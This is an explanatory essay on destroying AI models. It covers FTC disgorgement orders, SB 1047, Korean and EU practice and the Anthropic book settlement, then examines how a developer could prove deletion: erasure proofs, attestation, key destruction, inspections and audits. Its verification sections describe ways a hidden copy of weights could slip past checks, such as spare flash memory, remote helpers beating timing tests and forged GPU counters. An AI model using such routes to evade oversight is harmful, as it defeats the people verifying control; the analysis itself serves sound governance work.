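The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered the destruction of models most often. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* traces this remedy to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm, though Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought the FTC's case against Everalbum was the first.

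Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*, the FTC alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying this. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to destroy three kinds of material:

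- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- within 90 days, the "face embeddings" of users who had not consented to them
- within 90 days, any "Affected Work Product"

A face embedding is a list of numbers that software calculates from a picture of a face, so it resembles the stored activations described earlier. "Affected Work Product" meant any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users. Everalbum had to give the FTC a sworn statement for each of the three.

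In 2022 the FTC used nearly the same definition against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-loss app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the order as covering models or algorithms developed using personal information the app had collected from children. The companies again had 90 days to comply and had to provide a sworn statement.

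Companies had to give more detail about the data than about the models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that their statement on the data had to describe how they had notified parents and obtained consent, and the number of accounts involved. For the models, they only had to confirm the destruction. JD Supra's *No Time to Weight and Watch* found no indication of which algorithms the order affected, or whether there were any, so an outsider can't tell how many models, if any, the companies destroyed.

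The Rite Aid order went furthest. In December 2023 the FTC accused the drugstore chain of using face recognition in its shops without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. A federal judge approved the settlement two months later. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) required Rite Aid to destroy the photos and videos, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom", though it doesn't use the term "Affected Work Product".

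Rite Aid also had 60 days to identify every third party, except government bodies, that had received the images or anything derived from them. It had to send each recipient the complaint and the order, tell it to delete the material, and demand written confirmation. The FTC received copies of the instructions, and Rite Aid had to forward any replies within ten days.

| Case | Deadline for models | Confirmation | Duty to contact third parties |
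|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 90 days | sworn statement | none |
| WW and Kurbo | 90 days | sworn statement | none in Davis Wright Tremaine's list of duties |
| Rite Aid | 45 days | sworn statement | instruct them to delete, and demand written confirmation |

Third parties didn't have to swear to anything, and the deletion provision doesn't specify what should happen if one refused or didn't reply. Police departments that had received images could keep them.

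### What the wording covers

None of the three definitions mentions checkpoints, backups or distilled models, so a company has to work out whether their general wording covers these. "Any models" clearly covers a backup copy. It should also cover a checkpoint that the company saved after it began training on the photos, because that checkpoint is a model developed with them. An earlier checkpoint would fall outside the definition because it was trained without the photos.

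A student model is a harder case. If Everalbum had distilled its face recognition model using Ever users' photos as the inputs, it would have used their biometric information to develop the student. If the student had learned only from the teacher's answers about other pictures, Everalbum could have argued that it never used the protected data to develop it. The FTC could have replied that Everalbum did use that data "in part", because the teacher's answers depended on it. No court seems to have settled the question.

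The wording of the Rite Aid order makes this argument weaker, because a student model is more naturally described as "derived" from the photos, even if indirectly. The order also covered derived data as well as models, so stored embeddings, logits and synthetic images would probably all count.

California's legislature took a different approach in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It defined a "covered model derivative" as one of four things:

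- an unmodified copy of such a model
- a copy with changes after training other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- a copy combined with other software

A copy with more fine-tuning could count as a new covered model. Every item on the bill's list of derivatives starts from a copy of the weights, so the list would not cover generated text, cached activations, or a student model trained from random weights or from someone else's model. Training a public model on 16 billion tokens of a deleted model's text, as in the earlier example, needed about 10²² operations, far too few for the bill to treat the result as a new covered model.

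Late checkpoints would probably have been covered for a different reason. The example model from earlier sections had used 4 × 10²⁶ operations when it was 80 per cent trained, so a checkpoint from that point would exceed the bill's compute threshold by itself, and presumably its cost threshold too.

| What remains | Everalbum and WW ("developed using" the data) | Rite Aid ("derived" from the images) | SB 1047 ("covered model derivative") |
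|---|---|---|---|
| Backup of the weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Late checkpoint | yes | yes | probably, as a covered model |
| Fine-tuned version | yes | yes | yes, or as a new covered model |
| Student with its own weights | arguable | probably | no |
| Generated data | no, except Everalbum's face embeddings | probably | no |

SB 1047 required developers of the models it covered to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant they could stop training and running the model and every derivative they controlled. It did not require them to destroy the model, so a developer could have carried out a full shutdown and kept all the weights.

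### What a sworn statement is worth

A sworn statement makes lying risky, but it doesn't fix a poor search. The researcher in the previous section saved a compressed copy under the name "baseline_v2". An executive who had never heard of that copy could honestly swear that the company had destroyed every copy. This wouldn't be perjury, which requires knowingly swearing to something false.

Everalbum accepted that it might face civil penalties for each violation of its order, and keeping a model it should have destroyed would be a violation, even if by accident. The risk of penalties gives a company a good reason to search thoroughly, but only to the extent that it expects someone to discover what it missed.

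The FTC could look for such mistakes. For 20 years it could demand further sworn reports and company records from Everalbum, which would have ten days to respond. It could interview employees who agreed to talk. Everalbum also had to keep all records needed to show that it had complied. An investigator could check much of what the company had sworn to with access logs and a lineage graph.

There is no public sign that an investigator did this in any of the three cases. *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, from the US privacy group EPIC, mentions independent assessments among that order's requirements, but the deletion provision doesn't call for one. It relies on Rite Aid's statement and on whatever confirmations the third parties sent back.

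### South Korea and Europe

On January 22, 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), ordered Alipay to destroy a model to deal with "the root cause of violations" (PIPC, 2025). The payment company Kakao Pay had sent Alipay data on about 40 million people without proper consent. Alipay used the data to build the model, which estimated for Apple whether each customer would have enough money to pay for App Store purchases.

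The announcement gives no deadline and doesn't explain how Alipay must prove that it complied, though the formal order may be more specific. The announcement also refers to a single model, but Kakao Pay sent new data every day from June 2019 to May 2024, and Alipay used it to update the model, so there were probably many versions. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that Alipay had to destroy all the scoring models it had built with the data. That would make more sense, since the older versions probably worked nearly as well as the latest one.

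The announcement doesn't mention the scores either. Alipay had calculated them for millions of people, and anyone who had kept both the scores and the customer data could have trained a replacement model to reproduce the scores.

*Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Seoul court upheld the PIPC's penalty against Kakao Pay. The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reports that the company was considering an appeal. Neither article reports whether Alipay has destroyed the model.

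The PIPC sometimes arranges to check compliance. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, an opinion piece by the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, describes an April 2025 order that required DeepSeek to delete user data it had sent abroad and to undergo follow-up audits. That order covered data, but regulators could require the same kind of audit when they order a model destroyed.

European regulators appear to have the power to order a model's destruction but have rarely, if ever, used it. In *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, answered a question from Ireland's regulator about what should follow if a company developed a model with unlawfully processed personal data. According to Fox Rothschild's summary, *What Happens if an AI Model Is Developed with Unlawfully Processed Personal* (2024), regulators may order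 the company to erase some or all of the dataset, the model itself, or both. They must consider whether erasing the model is proportionate, including whether the company could retrain it instead. Min wrote in 2025 that European authorities had so far concentrated on the underlying data.

### The Anthropic settlement

The largest recent destruction agreement covers book files but not the models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for downloading pirated books from the online collections Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before costs and fees. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

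Anthropic also agreed to destroy the downloaded files and any copies made from them, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the authors. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives a deadline of 30 days after final judgment and states that Anthropic must certify the destruction in writing. If the 30 days ran from the judgment in the July order, the deadline was August 19, 2026. The summaries don't mention an oath, so the certification may carry less legal weight than the statements the FTC required.

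The duty to destroy copies made from the originals matters because engineers convert books to plain text, remove duplicates and mix them with other data, and each step can create another copy. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit* mentions an exception for scanned copies. The exception probably exists because Anthropic had also bought printed books and scanned them, which the judge had earlier ruled lawful.

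Lieff Cabraser reports that Anthropic also certified that it had not used material from the two collections in any commercial model. Courthouse News reported that Anthropic certified it *had* used the collections, but this is probably a mistake, since Lieff Cabraser represented the authors and helped negotiate the agreement. If the certification is accurate, destroying the commercial models would have removed nothing that came from the pirated files, which may be why the authors didn't need them destroyed. It doesn't rule out that Anthropic used the material in research models it never sold, and the published descriptions don't mention any way for the authors to check the certification.

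The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading of the listed books and past training on them, but kept any claims about the models' outputs and about anything Anthropic did after August 25, 2025. A court could therefore still consider the models in a later case.

### When the law forbids deletion

A company involved in a lawsuit usually has to keep anything that might be evidence, even if it would otherwise delete it. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, for example, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations it would normally have erased because users had deleted them. The newspaper had asked in the same case for the destruction of every GPT model that incorporated its articles.

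The order covered most consumer accounts and many business users of OpenAI's API. The company objected that the order overrode promises OpenAI had made to users. The duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, except for some accounts the newspaper had identified, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

If OpenAI had decided during those months that one of its models was too dangerous to keep, it could have deleted the weights but not the logs, which someone could have used to train a student model. If a lawsuit had concerned what the model itself could do, the weights might have been evidence too.

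The FTC's Everalbum order made an exception for material that the company was legally required to keep. Everalbum had to describe this material in detail in a sworn statement and name the specific law, court order or other obligation that required keeping it. Within 30 days of that obligation ending, the company had to destroy the material and confirm this in another sworn statement. A developer with a dangerous model could voluntarily follow the same procedure, so that outsiders would know that the deletion was incomplete and why.

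The developer could also make the preserved copy hard to use. For example, it could encrypt the weights under a new key, split the key between itself, the opposing side and the court, and have the shares destroyed once the case ended. The court would have to agree, since the parties might need to run the model to examine it.

### Whether destroying a model is a good remedy

Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders that make wrongdoers give up their profits. The main argument for it is that a model keeps the benefit of its training data even after the data is deleted. If Everalbum had erased only the photos, its software would have recognised faces just as well. The legal scholar Tiffany Li, in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), called the lasting imprint of data on a model its "algorithmic shadow". Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner at the time of the Everalbum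 case, described the order as a "course correction" because it did not let the company keep what it had gained from its alleged deception.

If a regulator requires a company to delete only the data, the company can end up better off for having broken the law. It would still have a finished model, while honest competitors would have to collect their data with consent.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that the punishment can be grossly disproportionate, because the phrase "in whole or in part" applies however little the unlawful data contributed. If a company trained a language model on 15 trillion tokens, and 15,000 of them came from documents it had no right to use, those tokens would be a billionth of the data, and the model would be practically the same without them. Read literally, the wording of the Everalbum order would still require the company to destroy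 a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars, along with everything fine-tuned from it. Wilf-Townsend would keep the remedy but have courts weigh the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and the available alternatives. The EDPB's proportionality requirement supports a similar approach.

One alternative is to retrain without the unlawful data, which takes nearly as much computation as the original training if the data was there from the start. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille et al., 2023) describes ways to prepare for this, such as dividing the data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate component on each. If one part turns out to be unlawful, the developer destroys and retrains only that component, which takes about 5 per cent of the computation needed to retrain everything. However, separately trained components tend to perform worse together than one model trained on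 all the data.

Christina Lee raises another objection in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. She argues that many companies contribute to a modern AI system, and that destroying a model can hurt customers who did nothing wrong while its developer avoids much of the loss. She distinguishes destroying a model because of how a company made it from destroying one because of the harm it does in use, which is more like recalling a faulty product.

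Deleting a model because it is dangerous belongs in the second group, so the argument about proportionality changes. It no longer matters whether only a billionth of the data was tainted, because the danger comes from what the whole model can do. Harm to innocent customers still matters, but a developer or regulator would have to weigh it against the harm the model might cause.

The existing orders would be poor templates for that kind of deletion, since they allow a company to lawfully rebuild what it deleted. Everalbum could train a new face recognition model once it had users' clear consent, and nothing in the order required the new model to be less accurate. That is reasonable when the company's offense was how it obtained its data. An order against a dangerous model would have to name the dangerous capability as well as the data, and require the company to test its other models for that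 capability.

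## Can a developer prove to an outsider that nothing remains?

A developer can't prove that no copy of a model remains anywhere. It can prove narrower claims, such as that it has overwritten a particular device, and it can organise its training and storage so that secretly keeping a copy would be difficult and risky. It has to collect much of the evidence for this before the deletion, and some before training starts.

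### Possession and absence

If an outsider already has the hash of model A's final weights, the developer can prove that it has a copy by handing over the file for the outsider to hash and compare. To prove that it has no copy, the developer would have to show this for every place where one could be. After an inspector has searched 9,999 of 10,000 drives, the whole model could still be on the last one. Even searching every drive might not be enough, because well-encrypted weights look like random data, and an inspector couldn't tell a hidden copy from the random data left by an ordinary wipe.

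Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls verifiably deleting weights "an unsolved problem". Ordinary training puts many copies on many chips, and the weights of the leading open models take up only about 1 TB. The developer is also better placed than any outside thief to extract a copy from secure hardware. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is mainly concerned with governments that don't trust one another. He thinks they would do better to prevent the training of extremely dangerous models, because once one exists they would have to monitor the computers that could run it.

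A regulator's task is easier if the company wants to comply, because the main risk is then a copy the company has overlooked. But the regulator can't be sure of the company's intentions, so it needs evidence that would also expose a lie.

### Proofs of secure erasure

Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, avoided the search problem for small devices, such as wireless sensors that malware may have infected. Instead of looking for unwanted data, the verifier fills the device's whole memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything else:

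1. The verifier generates as much random data as the device can store, and sends it.
2. The device writes this filler over everything in its memory.
3. The device takes the last part of the filler, at least 128 bits, as a key. It uses the key to calculate a short digest of the rest and sends the digest back.
4. The verifier does the same calculation on its own copy of the filler and compares the results.

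Suppose a device with 1,000 KB of memory keeps 10 KB of old data. It has room for only 990 KB of the filler, and it can't compress the filler because random data has no patterns. It also can't calculate the digest piece by piece as the filler arrives, because the key comes last. (An ordinary hash has no key, so the device could process each piece and throw it away.) Without all the filler, the device has almost no chance of returning the right digest.

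In Perito and Tsudik's test on a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the filler took about 59 seconds and computing the fastest digest took another 28 seconds.

The proof works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has and nobody has altered the hardware. The device must also have no outside help during the test, since a second machine could store the filler and calculate the digest for it. Finally, the device needs a small program in read-only memory to carry out the steps.

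To save time, the verifier can ask for a digest of randomly chosen blocks instead of the whole memory. If the device has failed to store m of d blocks and the verifier checks t of them, then

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − m/d)^t

With 51 of 5,120 blocks missing and 512 checked, this gives about 99.4 per cent. (Perito and Tsudik print 99.94 per cent, apparently by mistake.)

Later researchers relaxed some of these requirements. *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2014) introduced the first protocols in which the amount of data exchanged grows more slowly than the size of the memory while the computation stays manageable. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, by Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues, allows the device to have an outside helper, provided the helper is too far away to answer in time. The verifier requests one random block at a time and rejects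 any reply that arrives too late to have come from the device itself.

One of their protocols also replaces the filler with a short seed. The device expands the seed into a long series of values, each calculated from earlier ones, and fills its memory with them. If it leaves some out to save space, it has to repeat a long chain of calculations when the verifier asks for them, and it answers too late. In an example with 100 KB of memory, Bursuc and colleagues calculate that 112 timed questions would reduce the device's chance of secretly keeping 6 KB to about 1 in 1,000, given some limits on how it can cheat.

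### Emptying a data centre

Suppose a developer wants to prove that it has erased everything in a data centre with 10 petabytes (10,000 TB) of storage. Sending that much filler over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes

10¹⁶ bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 8 × 10⁵ seconds, or about nine days.

A hundred such links would cut this to just over two hours, although the drives might need longer to write the data. The greater difficulty is that model A's 2 TB of weights would take up only 0.02 per cent of the space.

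Random checks can find a gap that small in storage the verifier knows about. If the developer left out 2 TB of filler to make room for the weights, checking about 23,000 random 1 MB blocks, or only 23 GB of data, would reveal the gap with 99 per cent probability.

But the checks cover only the 10,000 TB that the developer has declared, and the weights could be in another 2 TB that the verifier doesn't know about. Flash drives also have hidden spare memory, which altered drive software might be able to use. The smallest amount that Wei and colleagues found was 6 per cent of a drive's advertised size. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 TB of flash drives would have 600 TB of spare memory, enough for 300 copies of model A. The servers' main memory could also hold a copy during the test. The simplest way to cheat would be to copy the weights to a single drive and carry it out of the building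 before the test.

Timing the answers probably wouldn't rule out help from a machine elsewhere, because large drives are slow. A flash drive takes roughly a tenth of a millisecond to return a block, and in that time a signal in optical fibre can travel about 10 km and back. A machine several kilometres away, with the missing filler in fast memory, could therefore answer as quickly as a drive in the data centre that actually stores the filler.

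The test also destroys everything the developer wants to keep. Perito and Tsudik's protocol partly solves this by using an encrypted version of the device's next contents as the filler. The verifier releases the key only after the device has passed. A developer could restore its other models and data this way, but would have to store them elsewhere during the test. Any mislabelled copy of model A among them would be restored too.

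Proofs of erasure are therefore better suited to single machines, such as a server that the developer is about to sell or return to a cloud company. For a whole data centre, they could show that the drives the developer has declared are erased, which guards against an oversight much better than against a deliberate lie.

### Hardware attestation

If the weights have only ever existed in readable form inside machines that can't export them, a hidden copy is much less likely. Some processors and GPUs have security features that could provide evidence of this. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. A developer could use these signatures as follows:

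1. The developer and an outside auditor approve software that can train or run the model but can't save its weights unencrypted.
2. When a machine starts, its chip signs a hash of the software that the machine has loaded.
3. The service that controls the encryption keys checks the signature. If the software is on the approved list, the service releases the data key and records this in a log that the auditor can read.
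4. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory.

If this arrangement was in place from the first step of training, the log would list every machine that had ever held readable weights. The developer could then stop those machines and destroy the key. NVIDIA's security mode, confidential computing, also overwrites GPU memory when a program releases it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how the driver splits a large area of memory into chunks and sends a command to wipe each one. The commands are signed so that an untrusted program on the same machine can't tamper with them.

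All of this depends on the developer being unable to tamper with its own chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have broken NVIDIA's protection at low cost, and that NVIDIA does not intend it to stop advanced physical attacks. A developer has its GPUs on site and can take as long as it likes to attack them. The paper also says that even high-end GPUs like the H100 have no tamper-proof log of their use, and that someone who controls the host computer can reset or forge the GPU's counters.

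Monfared and colleagues propose measurements that don't require trusting the chip. One of them times a calculation to see whether a block of data is in the GPU's own memory or has to come from slower memory elsewhere. A verifier might fill a GPU's memory with random data and use this timing test to show that the memory contains nothing else. But the researchers describe their measurements as indicators of how someone is using a GPU, and don't claim that they would stop a determined cheat.

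*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to make attestation reliable against well-resourced states. Attestation is more convincing when faking it would require a company's staff to mount a sophisticated attack on their own machines. It covers only the period after it begins, so a developer who adds it to an existing model can't use it to show that no earlier copy escaped.

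### Hashes recorded during training

A developer can give an auditor the hash of each checkpoint when it saves the file. This hash is called a commitment, because the developer can't later pass off a different file as the checkpoint. If the developer later deletes the checkpoints in front of witnesses, the auditor can first hash each file to confirm that it is the real checkpoint and not a worthless file that the developer is calling model A.

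The auditor can also compare the list of commitments with the records of erased files. If the developer committed to 200 checkpoints and can account for only 197, it has to explain the other three. But the list doesn't show how many copies of a checkpoint exist, because they all have the same hash. A developer could also save an extra checkpoint without recording it.

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a way to check whether a developer has left out a whole training run. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and a verifier repeats some of the work to check the entries. If the register accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a large secret run. This could expose an unrecorded student model if training it took a lot of computation, but not a copied file, because copying 2 TB takes almost no computation.

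### Watching the destruction of a key

If one key encrypts model A's whole lineage, outsiders can watch the developer destroy that key instead of tracking thousands of files. They first need to know that it is the right key. They could pick several encrypted checkpoints at random, have the hardware security module decrypt them, and compare their hashes with the commitments made during training. The developer would then erase the key and crush the module, and the outsiders would confirm the module's serial number.

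This shows that one working copy of the key no longer exists, but not that it was the only copy or that nobody decrypted the weights earlier and saved them elsewhere. Asking the developer to try to open the files afterwards proves little, since the developer could pretend to have lost the key.

Outsiders get better evidence if they help create the key. Before training, witnesses could watch the module generate a key that it will export only as six encrypted shares, any four of which can rebuild it. The developer keeps three shares and the outsiders keep three, so neither side can rebuild the key alone. When the outsiders destroy their shares, they know first-hand that the backup is useless. They then need to trust the developer only about copies of the weights that the key didn't protect, and the manufacturer about the module's design.

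The main drawback is that the developer can't recover its model after an accident without the outsiders' help. A developer might reasonably refuse to give a competitor or a foreign government that much control, but it might accept an auditor or a group of institutions.

### Inspecting declared facilities

Researchers have proposed detailed systems for checking that countries follow AI agreements. Most of these systems monitor computing hardware. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that computing power can be measured and that few companies have much of it. A file of weights has neither advantage, because anyone can copy it to ordinary equipment.

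In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They designed the layers to oversee thousands of AI chips running for several months. They expect that the layers based on chips, network devices and sensors could be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress.

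Such a system would be useful after a deletion if the remaining ways to recover the model take a lot of computation. Finishing model A from an 80 per cent checkpoint in 29 days, as in the earlier example, would take about 100,000 GPUs, which inspectors could hardly miss. They would be much less likely to notice a small fine-tuning run.

The current a GPU draws also gives some indication of what it is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which software used this current to distinguish training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on types of model it hadn't seen. An operator could try to disguise training from inspectors, for example by corrupting the reference measurements.

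Running a hidden copy is harder to detect than training a new model. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may run on only a few. Storing it requires none. *Article VII*, a draft treaty provision from If Anyone Builds It, would have operators power off AI hardware when inspectors couldn't otherwise be confident about its use, with continued checks that it stayed off. This would prevent anyone from using a hidden copy on that hardware, but the copy would still exist.

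Inspectors could also watch for weights leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that hashes all data entering or leaving the data centre. The operator has to keep the original data, and an auditor can later pick any hash and have a secure facility check the data behind it. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

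A stolen model might be a much smaller share of the traffic than that. Suppose a data centre sends out 9,000 TB over three months, including 2 TB of weights disguised as ordinary answers to customers. If all the records are the same size, 3,200 checks would have only about an even chance of finding one that contains weights. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would take roughly 13,500 checks, which still seems practical. But the system works only if guards also stop people from carrying drives out or connecting a hidden transmitter, and it doesn't cover undeclared data centres.

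Limiting where the weights can go makes all these checks more useful. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification suggests that monitoring every copy of a deployed model may be possible if the developer can secure the weights in a few data centres. But inspectors would have to be in place before the model existed, or they couldn't rule out a copy made before they arrived.

An agreement also needs someone willing to demand an inspection. According to AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, countries tend not to use their right to demand special inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. It recommends that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, but a hidden file wouldn't cause such activity until somebody used it.

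### Auditors, whistleblowers and penalties

An outside auditor can make the developer's records more convincing by choosing which drives, logs and employees to check, so that the developer can't prepare only the harmless ones. The auditor can also compare records that different people control. For example, if the network log shows a 2 TB transfer that is missing from the registry of copies, someone has to explain it.

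Employees may know about unrecorded copies. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, since both have strong precedents and can cover many kinds of claim. Baker and colleagues are less certain, because the result depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

A hidden copy is much more likely to be reported when many people know about it. If each person has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 5 per cent for one person, 64 per cent for 20 and 92 per cent for 50. A secret training project needs many skilled people, while keeping a drive in a safe may need only one, so whistleblowers offer less protection against a hidden copy than against a hidden training run. Exposure becomes more likely if the company starts using the copy, because more people then have to know.

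Penalties matter more when detection is likely. Suppose keeping a forbidden copy is worth $200 million to a company, and it expects a 5 per cent chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed $4 billion for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million. Criminal liability for executives who knowingly sign a false statement could be a stronger deterrent.

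### What tests on the surviving models can show

After deleting model A, the developer will probably still have other models, and outsiders may want proof that these contain nothing from A. Researchers have studied a similar problem in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. They usually check the result by comparing it with a model trained from scratch without those examples.

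Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that nobody can prove or disprove a claim of unlearning from the weights alone, because different training data can produce the same weights. Training software often adjusts the weights by the average correction from a small batch of examples. If two examples would change a weight by 2 and 4, the average change is 3. Two other examples that would each change it by 3 have the same effect, so nobody can tell from the finished weight which pair the developer used.

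Likewise, a developer can't use a student model's weights to prove that the student never learned from model A's answers, because training on text from another source might have produced the same weights. An auditor needs a trustworthy record of the training, preferably with commitments the developer made at the time.

Tests of a model's behaviour can also depend on details nobody recorded. In *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, Shen and Li (2026) audited 263 published checkpoints of image-recognition models. Along with their weights, these models store running averages of their activations, which they use to rescale later activations. Shen and Li recalculated the averages from data the models were supposed to remember, without changing any weights, and repeated the published tests.

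In 47 of the 221 checkpoints studied in more detail, accuracy on the supposedly forgotten data changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. Some of the 47 came from a method whose average result hardly changed, so a method's good record doesn't guarantee that a particular checkpoint will pass. In one case, the gap between accuracy on the forgotten data and on new test data rose from 4.1 to 5.7 percentage points, exceeding the 5-point limit for a pass.

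Only twelve of the 263 verdicts changed, and only two of those changes survived the strictest checks. The cause seemed to be outdated averages rather than surviving traces of the removed data. Language models generally don't store such averages, so this problem doesn't carry over to them. But the audit is a good reason to test the exact files a developer plans to keep, including any settings stored with them, instead of relying on tests of similar models.

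Testing can show that a surviving model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model has none. The short retraining tests described earlier make a negative result more convincing, but they can't show where an ability came from or that no other model has it.

### A model attestation

The statement "model A has been deleted" combines claims that need very different evidence. The developer could instead sign a model attestation with a separate statement for each kind of material and a description of what each statement doesn't cover.

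*What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (Ramesh, 2026) examines deletion certificates for a much simpler system than a trained model, a memory that stores entries while a program runs. An entry with zero weight has no effect on the current output, so removing it doesn't change that output. But in one of Ramesh's examples, adding a new entry later would have given the removed one a positive weight, so the certificate was correct only until the memory changed. Ramesh lists what each claim doesn't cover, including deletion from a model's weights.

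For a large language model, the attestation might look like this:

| Subject | Statement | Evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No readable copy remains on the listed systems, including compressed and fine-tuned versions | searches by an auditor using hashes and fingerprints; records of wiped drives | unlisted storage; copies hidden by encryption |
| Keys | The developer destroyed every known copy of the lineage key on a stated date | witnesses' reports; outsiders' destruction of their own shares | unknown copies of the key; weights that someone decrypted earlier |
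| Checkpoints | The developer erased every checkpoint saved after a stated point in training | commitments from training, matched to erasure records | checkpoints that nobody recorded; what someone could rebuild from earlier ones |
| Students | The developer deleted the listed students or kept them after stated tests | training records; an auditor's tests of the exact files | unrecorded students; abilities that the tests missed |
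| Datasets | The developer erased generated text, logits and activations, apart from listed exceptions | lineage records; test training on any dataset that it kept | text that outsiders collected; gains from stronger base models |
| Third parties | The developer told every known recipient to erase its copies and attached their replies | transfer logs, contracts and signed confirmations | false replies; recipients who didn't answer; stolen copies |

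Different people should sign different parts. An executive may know nothing about the checkpoints, while the engineer who ran the storage system can state exactly which buckets she searched. Witnesses and auditors should sign only for what they saw or tested.

The attestation should also state the least compute that, as far as the developer knows, would be enough to restore the model. Suppose the developer of model A has kept four early checkpoints for research, the latest from 20 per cent of the way through pretraining. The developer could state that finishing pretraining from that checkpoint would take 80 per cent of the original pretraining compute, and that tests on all four found no sign of the dangerous capability. If it has also kept a student model or a large set of worked solutions, it has to consider whether either could be used to restore the model with less compute.

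Public base models keep improving, so some statements will become outdated even if nobody breaks a promise. Each statement therefore needs a date, and the developer should repeat the tests on student models and datasets when much stronger base models appear. If an old backup turns up, the developer should tell everyone who received the attestation, explain who had access to the copy, and correct the statement that omitted it.
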